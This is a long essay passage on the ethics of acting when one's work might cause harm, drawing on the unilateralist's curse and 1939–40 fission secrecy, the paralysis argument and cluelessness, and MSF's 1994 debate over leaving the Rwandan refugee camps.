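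Unlike these agents, the physicists of 1939 tended to make the same errors. Fermi, Bohr and Joliot all doubted that anyone would soon build a bomb. The French imagined one made from tons of natural uranium, and had not thought of plutonium or seriously considered separating out uranium-235, the rare form that the Hiroshima bomb used. If all five agents in the model made exactly the same error, either all of them would act or none would, and the probability of harm would stay at 16%. But comparing their opinions wouldn't correct the error.

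### When one refusal is enough

The curse also works in reverse, when any one agent can block a good plan. Suppose a plan has a true value of +1 but needs all five agents to take part. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so there is a 58% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others think good for the world.

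Joliot's decision fits both versions, because by acting alone he released information that others wanted to withhold and blocked a plan for secrecy that needed everyone to take part. An organisation that closes something others rely on, as Habryka's did with a shared office in 2023, is also acting on its own judgement. This matters to people who fear that their field does harm, because they may assume that stopping is the cautious choice.

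### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, people who act for the common good should become less willing to take or block an action on their own, enough that the unilateralist's curse would be expected to disappear if everyone did the same. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow it.

Collective deliberation means sharing evidence and arguments to try to reach agreement. This takes time, and people may not know who else could act. Sharing can also spread the information people want to contain. Szilard had to tell Joliot why neutrons might lead to bombs to ask him to keep quiet about them. Even well-informed people may still disagree, as Fermi and Szilard did.

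In the meta-rationality approach, each agent adjusts her own estimate. Her choice makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so she should estimate the action's value assuming that everyone else has judged it harmful. Careful bidders similarly bid less than they think an item is worth. Suppose the true values of possible actions vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Two agents will then do best if each acts only when her estimate is above 0.54, and for four agents the threshold rises to 1. With four agents and a true value of -1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of a harmful action from about 50% to about 9%. But an action worth +1, which at least one of the four would almost always have taken, now fails to happen about 6% of the time.

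*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that if this reasoning led everyone to stay silent whatever they thought, nobody could infer the others' opinions from their silence, and each would again have reason to follow her own judgement. The essay's solution is for each agent to act with a certain probability. In its example, fifteen scientists must decide whether to write a risky paper, and their impressions are right 75% of the time. If the paper is as likely to be good as bad and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a scientist with a favourable impression should write it about 15% of the time. By the essay's formula, a harmful paper then gets written 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows her first impression, but a beneficial paper goes unwritten 18% of the time. A majority vote does far better, with an error rate below 2%.

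With this method, Joliot would have asked a different question. He assumed that others would publish, and if they did, his choice mattered mainly for credit and funding. His choice could affect secrecy only if the others were holding back, so he should have asked what they might know in that case.

The remaining approach is moral deference, in which people keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. They can follow existing laws or customs, or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can choose to act only if she thinks a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would bring the chance of harm among five agents from 58% back down to 16%, and a majority vote would bring it down to about 3%.

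Fermi deferred in this way when he asked the *Physical Review* to wait. But only three people took part in that discussion, and it is not obvious who should have had a vote. By early April, Bohr and physicists in Britain and Washington had agreed to cooperate, so a wider vote might well have favoured delay. Joliot had little way of knowing this. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

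Bostrom and colleagues raise further difficulties about who should vote. People who can't take an action may still suffer from it, and some may be unable to take it only because they thought it harmful and never developed the means. This second difficulty is serious for anyone who consults colleagues about a suspect field. A chemist who left pesticide research because she thought it harmful will not be consulted, so a vote within the field will tend to favour its work.

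If a person thinks her contribution is good but her peers abstain, she should first find out why. Suppose the editor of the pesticide journal receives a recipe for an unusually toxic compound and learns that nine other journals rejected it as too dangerous. Their decisions are evidence that she may have misjudged it, and she should print it only if she has a strong reason to think they are wrong or can persuade most of them. If they rejected it because it was badly written, or never saw it, she learns nothing about the danger. This problem is less serious for most contributions to a field, because one more chemist adds only a little to what a thousand others do, while one published recipe can make the compound available to everybody.

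### Voluntary secrecy in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor in February 1940, and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists for the publications they gave up. The government's uranium committee did almost nothing about secrecy. At its April meeting, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

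That spring, Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made graphite, a form of carbon, suitable as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, had decided in 1939 that secrecy was hopeless, but he now sided with Szilard, and Fermi kept the result secret. Louis Turner at Princeton, who had predicted that a reactor would produce a new element that could undergo fission, later named plutonium, also delayed a paper after Szilard wrote to him.

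In June the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists about neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not realised that their work had anything to do with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped to settle the argument over secrecy. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed a censorship committee, in April according to the Smyth Report and around the start of June according to Weart. Journal editors agreed to send it papers on fission before printing them. The committee passed sensitive papers to a small number of researchers and planned to publish them eventually with their original dates. No law required anyone to cooperate, but Weart finds that censorship of American fission research was complete within weeks.

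The fall of France had made many physicists more willing to accept secrecy. Breit's arrangement also dealt with two of the objections that had defeated Szilard's plan. Authors could still expect credit, and they had less reason to fear that a rival would publish first, because nearly all important American physics papers went through the same few editors. A committee now made the decisions that laboratories had made separately, so a single optimist was much less likely to release a result.

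It is less clear how much this secrecy achieved. Weart argues that publishing the carbon figure might have changed the course of the war. German scientists wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, so they relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. But Ord reports that Soviet physicists published the correct properties of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the countries that most needed the information apparently didn't notice. The Germans also independently worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, about two months after Turner. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals.

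The unilateralist's curse applies imperfectly to publication. It describes cases where one agent's action is enough to produce the whole effect, but a paper reveals a secret only to readers who understand why it matters. The French estimate of April 1939 reached such readers at once. Soviet scientists paid no attention to the neptunium paper until 1943, after spies had alerted them to plutonium.

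### Whether people should conform more

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for further testing even if she suspects side effects, because later trials are meant to catch them. He thinks individuals need to worry about the curse mainly when disaster is a small possibility, regulation is weak, or a technology is new. All three conditions held in April 1939, when no institution could stop Joliot's laboratory from publishing. Breit's committee later provided that check, but it took more than a year and a German victory in France to create it, and by then the first dangerous publication could not be undone.

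Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, objects to the principle of conformity. He argues that people who defied their societies, such as Harriet Tubman, have done far more good than harm, and that punishment, loyalty and the desire to fit in already discourage people from acting alone. He allows that weapons technology calls for extra caution, but says that its dangers are widely understood and that altruists who act alone play at most a minor part. Neither claim fits fission well, because several of the best physicists in the world doubted the danger, and Joliot, acting partly out of a principled belief in open science, decided the outcome.

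Szilard is a better example for Hornbein. He had no job in 1939, and most of his colleagues thought secrecy was alien to science. If he had deferred to them, there would have been no secrecy campaign for Joliot to reject. Strictly read, the principle of conformity would still have allowed him to argue, since it limits only what people do alone. But in practice, a community that teaches its members to distrust their own judgement may also discourage someone who is trying to warn it.

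Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The principle seems to imply that he should have kept quiet, unless the imagined vote includes the public. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels more easily than harmful ones, such as Thomas Austin, who brought rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting.

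An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) is franker. It admits that the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls this embarrassing. It then considers two explanations for why acting alone might have worked out well in the past. Humanity may have been lucky, having in effect made one large bet on science and won, in which case people should still adopt the principle now. Or the curse may have offset an excessive tendency to conform. If that tendency persists, removing only the curse could make things worse.

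The 2016 paper suggests that the pressure to conform has weakened in science, where people now win honours for being original and first. The fission case supports this. Joliot wanted to be first, and his funding partly depended on it. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality. Physicists in 1939 were already inclined by professional habit to publish, so the curse added to an existing bias instead of offsetting one. They had good reason to give more weight to colleagues who wanted to wait. Someone in a field that punishes dissent has less reason to defer, because her colleagues may be silent only out of fear.

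The 2013 version also warns that conformity can help the wrong people cooperate. People outside a criminal cartel may be safer if each boss is ready to leave whenever he thinks it best. The American physicists who withheld their work in 1940 hoped to keep a bomb from Hitler, but withholding it also protected their own country's lead, and few of them had any say in how their government used the bomb five years later.

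## An ordinary drive and the argument that fear of harm forbids acting

The physicists who kept quiet in 1940 could name the papers most likely to help Germany build a bomb. Most harm people cause is far harder to trace. Someone who resolves never to contribute to such harm may be unable even to drive to the shop for milk.

Her car holds up other traffic by a few seconds, which changes when strangers get home and whom they meet. Some of those strangers were going to conceive a child that day. Even a tiny delay probably means that a different sperm, out of about 200 million, fertilises the egg, so a different child is conceived. Everything that child does then depends partly on the drive, and so do the lives of the child's descendants.

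*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) uses road accidents to show how the harm builds up. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal. At that rate, a hundred motorists who exist because of the drive will be involved in about one fatal accident between them. Other people will live because the careless driver who would have killed them never came to exist. A single trip may not change who is conceived, but there is a significant risk that it will, and over the centuries it could cause thousands of deaths and prevent thousands of others.

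### From a trip to the shop to sitting still

A consequentialist judges acts only by their outcomes. Many other people believe in constraints, which are moral limits on harming someone even when the results would be better overall. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that these people, if they are consistent, should do as little as possible for the rest of their lives. They don't recommend this. They think the conclusion is absurd, and that anyone who accepts the usual constraints has to explain how to avoid it. Southan, in *Summary*, a digest of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, divides the argument into six assumptions:

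1. Doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm. It is worse to knock someone into a lake where she drowns than to leave her there when she fell in by herself.
2. Reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them by the same amount. A driver may not run over one person on a narrow path to reach five others before the tide does.
3. Allowing a benefit is as good as providing it. If you could save one person with the last vial of a drug, but someone else could save five with it, you should let them have it.
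4. The indirect, long-run effects of an act matter more than its immediate effects, because they reach far more people.
5. Nobody has reason to expect the long-run effects of an everyday act to do more good than harm.
6. Someone who sits still allows the future to happen, while someone who moves around helps to cause it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people will die early and 1,000 will be saved through distant chains of events, whether or not she drives. Count each benefit as +1, each harm she allows as -1 and each harm she does as -2. If she stays at home, the total is 1,000 - 1,000 = 0. If she drives, it is 1,000 - 2,000 = -1,000. The milk can't make up the difference. A much better reason for going out, such as saving a child's life, can't either, because the child's life and descendants will have long-run effects too.

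An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, objects that nobody has shown the extra weight on harm to be large enough. Most lives may contain enough good to outweigh the harm even when the harm counts double. But the additional good wouldn't change how driving compares with staying at home. With 10,000 benefits instead of 1,000, staying at home scores 9,000 and driving scores 8,000, so driving is still 1,000 behind. The objection succeeds only if providing a benefit is better than allowing one, or if an act can be permissible because its benefits outweigh its harms, even when a better option is available. Many people who believe in constraints would accept the second condition.

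Another objection is that she doesn't really do these distant harms, since other people's free choices come in between. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator. The dictator will choose to use them, and will buy from a competitor if the trader refuses, yet it still seems wrong to sell. They also reject the idea that a long and complicated chain of causes removes responsibility. If pressing a button starts a machine with millions of unknown parts and the machine kills a spectator, whoever pressed the button has killed that spectator.

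They are less sure that sitting still counts as merely allowing things to happen. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you have done more than allow her death. They suspect that such cases are unusual, and that if the argument doesn't require stillness, it will require something almost as unattractive, such as following every impulse and never making plans. A person could perhaps stay active without harming others by sealing herself in a bomb shelter, but driving there could itself harm someone.

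### Replies that keep the constraint

MacAskill and Mogensen's own answer to the argument is to work for the very long-term future. Someone who reduces the risk of human extinction may do enough expected good to outweigh the harm, even with the extra weight that harm is given. In the example, that would take more than 1,000 additional benefits. But this justifies only actions that serve that purpose, so a person could hardly ever go out for milk just because she felt like it. MacAskill and Mogensen accept this restriction because they think consequentialism demands much the same.

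The Forum essay argues that this reply fails by the argument's own standards. A longer human future could contain enormous suffering as well as great happiness. If harms weigh far more than benefits, even a small increase in the chance of that suffering could make it wrong to prolong human history. The reply also gives little help to someone who doubts her field, because she could use it only if she were already confident that her work did far more good than harm.

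Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, proposes a smaller change. She suggests that doing harm is worse than allowing it only when the act increases somebody's risk of harm, judged at the time of acting. In her doctoral thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), she explains the idea with a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge. If Ann puts a rock there, she endangers drivers who were safe before. If a rock is already there and she swaps it for an identical one, the new rock will probably fall at a different moment and hit a different car, but no driver is in more danger than before.

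Unruh thinks driving to the supermarket is like swapping the rocks. For any person who might live 200 years from now, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. In the earlier calculation, the harms that follow from driving would then count as -1 instead of -2. Both options would come to 0, so the choice would depend only on the milk.

MacAskill and Mogensen had already challenged a similar reply with an imaginary ambulance, whose computer prevents it from braking for a pedestrian whenever more patients on board would die as a result. They think it would be wrong to buy this ambulance, even though everyone in town might be safer with it. Unruh's version of the reply may survive this case. The ambulance raises each resident's chance of being run over, even if it lowers their overall chance of dying, while an ordinary drive raises no particular danger for anyone in the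 distant future. The arms trader seems a harder case for her. If the dictator can get the same weapons elsewhere, the sale puts nobody at greater risk, so her principle, read literally, removes the special reason to refuse it.

Her proposal does not help a chemist who knows that the compound she is developing will poison farm workers, because the chemist is creating a new danger, like someone putting a new rock on the rail. It might help George, because taking the weapons job in place of a keener rival would not increase the danger to civilians. But if hiring him allowed the laboratories to employ more chemists in total, the danger would increase and the full constraint would apply again.

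In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Chappell discusses a reply, which he credits to David O'Brien, that uses the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine rests on the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm, which MacAskill applied to the wheat speculator. The woman who drives to the shop doesn't intend any distant deaths, and they don't serve her purpose. If constraints cover only intended harm, she may go. Foreseen harm still makes an act wrong when it outweighs the expected benefits.

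This would help many people who work in a suspect field, because few of them intend the harm it does. They would be free to weigh the good against the bad, as in the earlier expected-value model, though they could still find that they ought to leave. But the reply would also seem to permit the driver to run over one person on the way to save five, since he doesn't intend that death either, and most people think he acts wrongly. Chappell guesses that such judgements mostly reflect how vivid the victim is. People recoil from hitting someone they can see but feel little about unknown victims in the distant future. He doubts that vividness justifies treating the two differently. If he is right, an editor who feels at ease about poisonings in a country she has never visited shouldn't find that feeling very reassuring.

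### Consequentialists and the unknown future

Consequentialists face a different problem. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that if an act's total consequences determine whether it is right, people have no idea which of their acts are right. They can see only a tiny part of those consequences, and the rest could easily reverse their judgement.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves rejects two common ways of dismissing this worry. Some philosophers have said that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond, but an act that changes who is born can have larger effects in later generations, as the people it brings into existence have children of their own. Others expect the good and bad effects to cancel out, but they usually won't. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or -1. The average total is 0, but the actual total will typically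 be about 80 above or below that. With a million effects, the typical distance grows to about 800. If the immediate benefit of the act is worth 1, it will almost certainly be too small to settle whether the act turns out for the best.

The driver can compare expected values without knowing how history will turn out. She has no more reason to think that driving would cause a distant event, such as a particular person's death in 2150, and staying at home prevent it than to think the reverse. If she gives the two possibilities equal probability, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, and she can decide based on the value of getting milk. A believer in constraints can accept the same probabilities and still be stuck, because she doesn't give harms and benefits equal weight.

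Lenman objects to treating the two possibilities as equally probable just because we have no reason to favour either. That inference relies on the principle of indifference, which can give contradictory answers. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that its cover has a single colour. The chance of red seems to be a half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but a tenth if you list ten colours. Greaves accepts that the principle must be restricted, but she thinks it is far less troublesome than Lenman does, and she relies on it for cases like the drive, which she calls cases of simple cluelessness.

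Complex cluelessness arises when someone has real evidence on both sides and no good way to weigh it. The editor of the pesticide journal may have reason to think that a larger field will find compounds less toxic to farm workers, but also that it will help manufacturers sell cheap poisons where nobody enforces safety rules. She can't assume that these effects cancel, because the evidence for them isn't symmetrical. Greaves believes that the principle of indifference doesn't help here and that people who try to do as much good as possible often face this problem. A reply to her, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks.

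### When neither option comes out ahead

One way to represent this kind of ignorance is to use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the editor is deciding whether to keep her journal open. She values continuing at +10 if the field turns out to be good and -10 if it turns out to be bad, and counts closing as 0. If p is the probability that the field is good, the expected value of continuing is:

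10p - 10(1 - p) = 20p - 10

If her evidence doesn't rule out any probability between 0.3 and 0.8, continuing is worth anything from -4 to +6. Continuing is better than closing at some of these probabilities and worse at others.

The two options aren't equally good either, because then any small advantage would break the tie, as the milk does for the driver. Suppose a donor offers the journal a grant that makes continuing worth 1 more. The range becomes -3 to +7, so the editor still can't decide. The grant would have to add more than 4 before continuing was better on every probability in her set. Doubts of this sort kept Habryka from deciding, and a modest extra reason on either side wouldn't have changed that.

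Closing the journal is worth 0 only because she chose to measure from that option, so the 0 doesn't make closing safer than continuing, whose range includes -4. If the journal closes, its authors may send their work to editors who don't ask for toxicity tests, or they may give up on a discovery that would have made spraying safer. She knows as little about the future without the journal as about the future with it. Had she counted continuing as 0, closing would have been worth between -6 and +4. A rule against doing anything that might be harmful would then forbid her to close, although nothing about the journal or the evidence has changed. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to stop, and she would need evidence that the harm is more likely than the good, or larger.

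### Rules for choosing anyway

She could pick the single probability that seems most reasonable and go by expected value. The midpoint of her range is 0.55, which gives continuing a value of +1. This rule always produces an answer, and it stops people from treating doubt as a reason to do whatever they already preferred. But the answer is as sensitive to the probability as in the earlier model, since at 0.49 she would close.

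A cautious editor might judge each option by the worst expected value in its range. That gives -4 for continuing and 0 for closing, so she closes. But as we just saw, the advice reverses if she measures from the other option. To apply the rule properly, she would have to estimate the whole future under each choice, which is much harder than estimating the difference between them. Another cautious rule is to minimise the most she could lose by choosing wrongly. She could lose at most 4 by continuing and 6 by closing, so she continues. This answer is the same whichever option she calls 0, but it depends on the ends of her range, which are probably the figures she knows least about.

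Keeping options open can do better than any of these. Suppose she could run the journal for a trial year, losing 1 unit of value but doing no harm, and then learn for certain whether the field is good. She would continue only if it was, so the trial would have an expected value of 10p - 1, or between 2 and 7. That is better than either closing or committing to continue, whichever probability in her set is correct. The example is optimistic, because a year rarely reveals what a field will do over decades. If she learned nothing that year, she would have lost 1 unit and would face the same problem again. Some decisions also can't be tried first, such as Joliot's, because he could not have taken back the neutron figure after publishing it.

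In 2025 several researchers proposed bracketing, a rule under which people set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide on the rest. Suppose the journal will also save one farmhand by printing a treatment for poisoning. Adding +1 to the range of -4 to +6 still leaves the editor undecided, but if she brackets the effect of the field's growth, only the farmhand remains and she keeps publishing. The rule resembles Lenman's suggestion that people should ordinarily disregard consequences they can't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen object to Lenman that no fixed probability can mark where foresight ends, since a chance small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may be far too large to ignore when a million are. Bracketing can avoid this objection because it discards effects for having an unclear overall direction, not for being improbable.

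The result can depend on how she groups the effects. Suppose an article would save one farmhand but also cause a manufacturer to close a plant in one valley and open a larger one in another. Three people will die in the valley that gets the new plant and one will be spared in the valley that loses the old one, but she doesn't know which valley is which. If she brackets each valley separately, only the farmhand is left to consider, so she should publish. But there will certainly be two more deaths across the two valleys combined, so publishing causes one more death than it prevents. Before bracketing, she has to check whether effects that are unclear individually have a clear total.

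Bracketing is most useful to someone whose fear is vague. A person with good evidence that her work will increase poisonings isn't clueless about that harm, so she can't set it aside. Bracketing is harder for the editor to accept, because she would be ignoring the effect that worried her.

### Advice on doing harm by accident

*Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a more practical guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from roughly the cautious rule that if one option might do great harm and the others wouldn't, people should drop it and choose the most promising of the rest. 80,000 Hours reasons that when large benefits seem to outweigh large harms, the conclusion depends on getting the details right, and the details are probably wrong. It admits that the options with the greatest potential for good often have the greatest potential for harm, so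 the rule may not leave much to choose from.

The rest of the advice concerns where the harm is likely to come from, which the formal rules take as given. 80,000 Hours thinks the danger is greatest in what it calls fragile fields. These fields are often new and lack a settled reputation, and people in them can't easily tell whether they are succeeding. It considers global health fairly safe and AI policy perhaps the riskiest area it recommends.

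Some of the harm comes from plain mistakes. In 1847 the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that fewer patients died when doctors washed their hands, but he handled his colleagues so badly that the hospital came to regard him as a crank and dropped the practice. Other harm is harder to see because it comes from preventing what somebody else would have done. A first-year medical student who takes charge of an injured pedestrian may stop a passer-by from calling an ambulance. An organisation can do the same to a field by announcing a project it never finishes or winning donations that would have gone to better work. The editor should look for these effects before she settles on a range such as -4 to +6. If she finds that another group would start a better journal once hers had closed, the range may shift far enough to settle the question.

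80,000 Hours also gives its own early enthusiasm for earning to donate as an example. The idea brought easy publicity, and many people still believe it is the organisation's main recommendation, although 80,000 Hours has said several times that most people should not do this. Early decisions in a small field can be hard to undo, so the article advises against growing too fast. An organisation that has hired too many people must dismiss some of them to return to its earlier size. The rule about keeping options open therefore applies to expansion too, even though expansion rarely feels irreversible while it is happening.

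The article also warns against pursuing one measurable goal too hard. When British hospitals faced penalties for keeping patients waiting more than four hours, some asked ambulances to drive more slowly. The article suggests looking for actions that seem good from several points of view, or very good from one and roughly neutral from the others. Its advice on acting alone is stricter than the majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues considered. If a significant minority of informed people still think, after discussing a project, that it would do substantial harm, 80,000 Hours advises against going ahead.

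That strictness may discourage the wrong people, since 80,000 Hours expects cautious readers to take its warnings most seriously, even though they need them least. And if a significant minority also thinks that stopping would do substantial harm, the editor can't use the rule to decide what to do about a journal that already exists.

The article sets aside the possibility that solving a field's problem would be bad. Most of its warnings depend on the assumption that a setback for the field is a loss. An editor who doubts pesticide chemistry as a whole can still follow the advice to prefer reversible steps and to seek out the best arguments against her plans. She has less reason to follow the advice to protect the field's reputation, because a good reputation attracts more chemists, and she doesn't know whether she wants more.

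## Médecins Sans Frontières in the Rwandan refugee camps

Doctors in the Rwandan refugee camps of 1994 were surer of the harm they were doing than the editor of the pesticide journal, who doesn't know whether her field does more harm than good. They knew that their aid was strengthening killers, some of whom they could name, but they still disagreed bitterly about whether to leave.

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in and around the Rwandan government organised a genocide in which soldiers and militiamen killed between 800,000 and one million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Meanwhile the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army, won the war. The defeated officials and soldiers fled to Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) and Tanzania, taking hundreds of thousands of Hutu civilians with them. Some went because they were threatened, many because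 they believed official propaganda, and others because they feared revenge by the RPF.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is a federation of medical charities whose national sections have their own boards. By late July 1994 it had more than 300 volunteers in Rwanda and the camps, which The Independent called its biggest mobilisation since its founding in 1971. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026), a case study in MSF's "Speaking Out" series, collects letters, minutes and reports from the time, along with later interviews. Because this is MSF's own history, it is a better guide to what its staff knew and argued than to how much difference they made.

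The first wave of refugees, 170,000 people, crossed into Tanzania on 29 April and settled at Benaco. In mid-July another 500,000 to 800,000 arrived around Goma in Zaire within five days. They had little clean water, and cholera broke out almost at once. A survey in Katale camp found that 8.3% of the people it covered had died in about three weeks. In August 300,000 to 400,000 refugees arrived around Bukavu, further south.

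### How aid reached the organisers of the genocide

The refugees arrived in Tanzania grouped by commune, the Rwandan unit of local government, with their mayors still in charge. Aid agencies laid out the camp by commune too and asked the leaders to list the people who needed food. De Torrenté, an administrator for MSF's French section, remembered that this worked smoothly. Within two weeks of the refugees' arrival, his team had organised a measles campaign that reached 90% of the children. He didn't yet understand that some of the people who made the camp orderly had organised the killing.

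The leaders' lists put Benaco's population at 340,000. MSF checked this figure against its vaccination records. It had vaccinated 75,009 children, about 90% of those eligible, so roughly 83,000 were eligible. If these children made up 45% of the population, the camp held about 185,000 people. After allowing for children who already had vaccination cards from Rwanda, MSF settled on 200,000 to 220,000. The leaders were therefore collecting food for at least 120,000 more people than lived in the camp.

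The leaders sold much of the surplus food. De Torrenté saw sacks of it in the market at Mwanza, a Tanzanian town, and said that the trucks that brought food into the camp left full. The leaders also taxed refugees' rations and the wages that aid agencies paid local staff, and they often chose who got those jobs. The United Nations refugee agency, UNHCR, employed mayors as assistants for $24 a month, although survivors had accused some of them of directing massacres. The leaders also selected the 300 refugees whom UNHCR recruited to keep order in Benaco.

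In Zaire the defeated army could take aid more openly. A UNHCR official told the newspaper *Libération* that soldiers seized 40% to 60% of the aid sent to the 100,000 refugees at Mugunga camp. At Katale, agencies sent food for 220,000 people, but a coordinator there thought the camp held no more than 140,000. Even so, about 10% of the refugees were malnourished.

The leaders also needed the refugees to stay, because a large civilian population attracted aid, gave the soldiers cover, and made the defeated government look as if it still represented a people. Leaders warned that the RPF would kill anyone who went home, and militias attacked those who tried. On 22 August attackers in Benaco killed 19 people who were returning to Rwanda or were suspected of planning to. Alain Destexhe, the secretary-general of MSF's international office, observed that better conditions in the camps also gave refugees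 less reason to leave. MSF's clinics had a large direct effect because they saved lives, but they also had a harmful size effect because they helped sustain the camps.

### A strike that partly worked

On 15 June several thousand armed refugees forced UNHCR to let Jean-Baptiste Gatete, known as an organiser of the genocide in his commune, remain in Benaco. The aid agencies stopped work in protest. Most returned after two days, but MSF's foreign staff stayed away for about a week while its Rwandan employees kept its services running. MSF's French section asked for neutral police, a census, smaller camps and the removal of leaders responsible for the genocide.

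MSF got some of what it asked for. After a census in early July, the number of people receiving food fell from 350,000 to 230,000. Gatete left, and Tanzania agreed in principle to send 350 police. By October, international agencies were supervising distribution to individual families, and the French section's coordinator in Tanzania no longer saw large-scale diversion. But there were still only 20 police for about 350,000 refugees, and the leaders still controlled the population.

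The strike is the best evidence in Binet's account that an agency could change how the camps worked by threatening to leave. De Torrenté later judged that this approach had trapped the French section, because withdrawal was its only real means of pressure. Staying after its demands failed would make its next threat less credible, but if it left, it could no longer bargain over how the camps ran.

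### The French section decides to leave

At the end of September, the French section's team in Goma told headquarters in Paris that it couldn't go on as before. Three senior figures from MSF toured the region, and on 14 October they met the field coordinators in Kigali, the Rwandan capital. Almost everyone at the meeting found the situation intolerable. They agreed to lobby governments and the UN for six weeks, then meet again to assess progress and, if necessary, prepare to withdraw.

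The MSF sections never settled how much progress would be enough. Before the tour, they had listed possible grounds for leaving, such as clear diversion of aid to an army or a failure to reach the most vulnerable refugees. But the coordinators in Tanzania wrote afterwards that the Kigali meeting had set no specific criteria, and that they would have to rely on a broad "feeling" about whether things had improved. Hanna Nolan, who worked on humanitarian policy for the Dutch section, warned that MSF had no hard figures on how much aid disappeared or whether the losses were making refugees malnourished.

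On 28 October, two weeks into the six-week period, the French board voted to leave all the camps within a month. It believed the other sections did not really intend to leave. Fiona Terry, who ran the French section's work in Tanzania, learned of the decision by fax. She was furious, even though she had become convinced in Kigali that MSF should withdraw, partly because she found the arguments for staying so weak. She asked why Paris had consulted its staff if it had already decided. She also argued that food diversion in Tanzania was too limited to justify leaving. She wrote that "we will only look stupid" if the Dutch and Spanish sections simply took over the French clinics.

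### The reasons for leaving and staying

Dominique Martin, a programme manager in Paris, replied to Terry that the diversion of aid was a secondary issue. A census might reduce theft, he argued, but the leaders would still control the camps and gain authority from working with respected charities. "We cannot allow our presence to strengthen the legitimacy of criminals," he wrote. He also argued that MSF was not obliged to help every population in need, because its only mandate was the one it chose for itself. He added that people were "not just bellies" and that the refugees had lost their freedom to choose.

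The French section also argued, less convincingly, that the medical emergency was over. In September its board had heard that 3 to 6 people in every 10,000 were dying each day in Goma, figures recorded in the minutes as alarming. On the board's estimate of 300,000 refugees, that meant 90 to 180 deaths a day. Bernard Pécoul, the section's general director, later said that the emergency had ended in Tanzania but was "far from over" in the other camps. The team in Bukavu feared that civilians would die if it left immediately.

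Nolan had set out the Dutch position in July. MSF's charter required it to treat people without discrimination, she wrote, and "we are not judges who have the evidence to decide who is guilty." In October she argued that MSF was still reaching vulnerable people, might still persuade the UN to act, and could report abuses because it was present. "If we leave, it is our last step," she warned. Some Dutch coordinators added that MSF gave medical care, mainly to women and children, and did not supply the food that the leaders were stealing.

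José Antonio Bastos, the Spanish section's coordinator in Tanzania, saw withdrawal as punishing innocent people for what others had done. He guessed that a camp of 400,000 might contain 50,000 militiamen, leaving 350,000 people who had not belonged to a militia, many of them children. Alex Parisel, the Belgian coordinator in Goma, called the French withdrawal "a desperate, media-focused missile launch" that might miss its target. The Belgian board did not rule out leaving, but wanted to try every other form of pressure first. The Belgian section planned to concentrate on children, lower the wages of local staff in the camps and put more resources into Rwanda. Binet describes this as a strategy of "humanitarian resistance", meant to weaken the leaders' control over aid.

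The distinction between medicine and food only partly answers MSF France's objection. Clinics paid local staff whose wages the camp leaders could tax, and in Benaco a former broadcaster for Radio Mille Collines, which had encouraged the genocide, gave political speeches in MSF Spain's dispensary. But the distinction does weaken the claim that MSF was feeding an army, because most of the food came through other organisations and would have kept arriving after every MSF doctor had left.

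Terry remembered the Kigali meeting as a debate about impact versus duty. Some people wanted to leave only when their departure would do the most to change policy, so they needed time to collect evidence. Others mainly wanted to end their own part in what was happening. Like George's two possible commitments concerning chemical weapons, these aims can conflict. Leaving may fully achieve the second group's aim even if it saves nobody.

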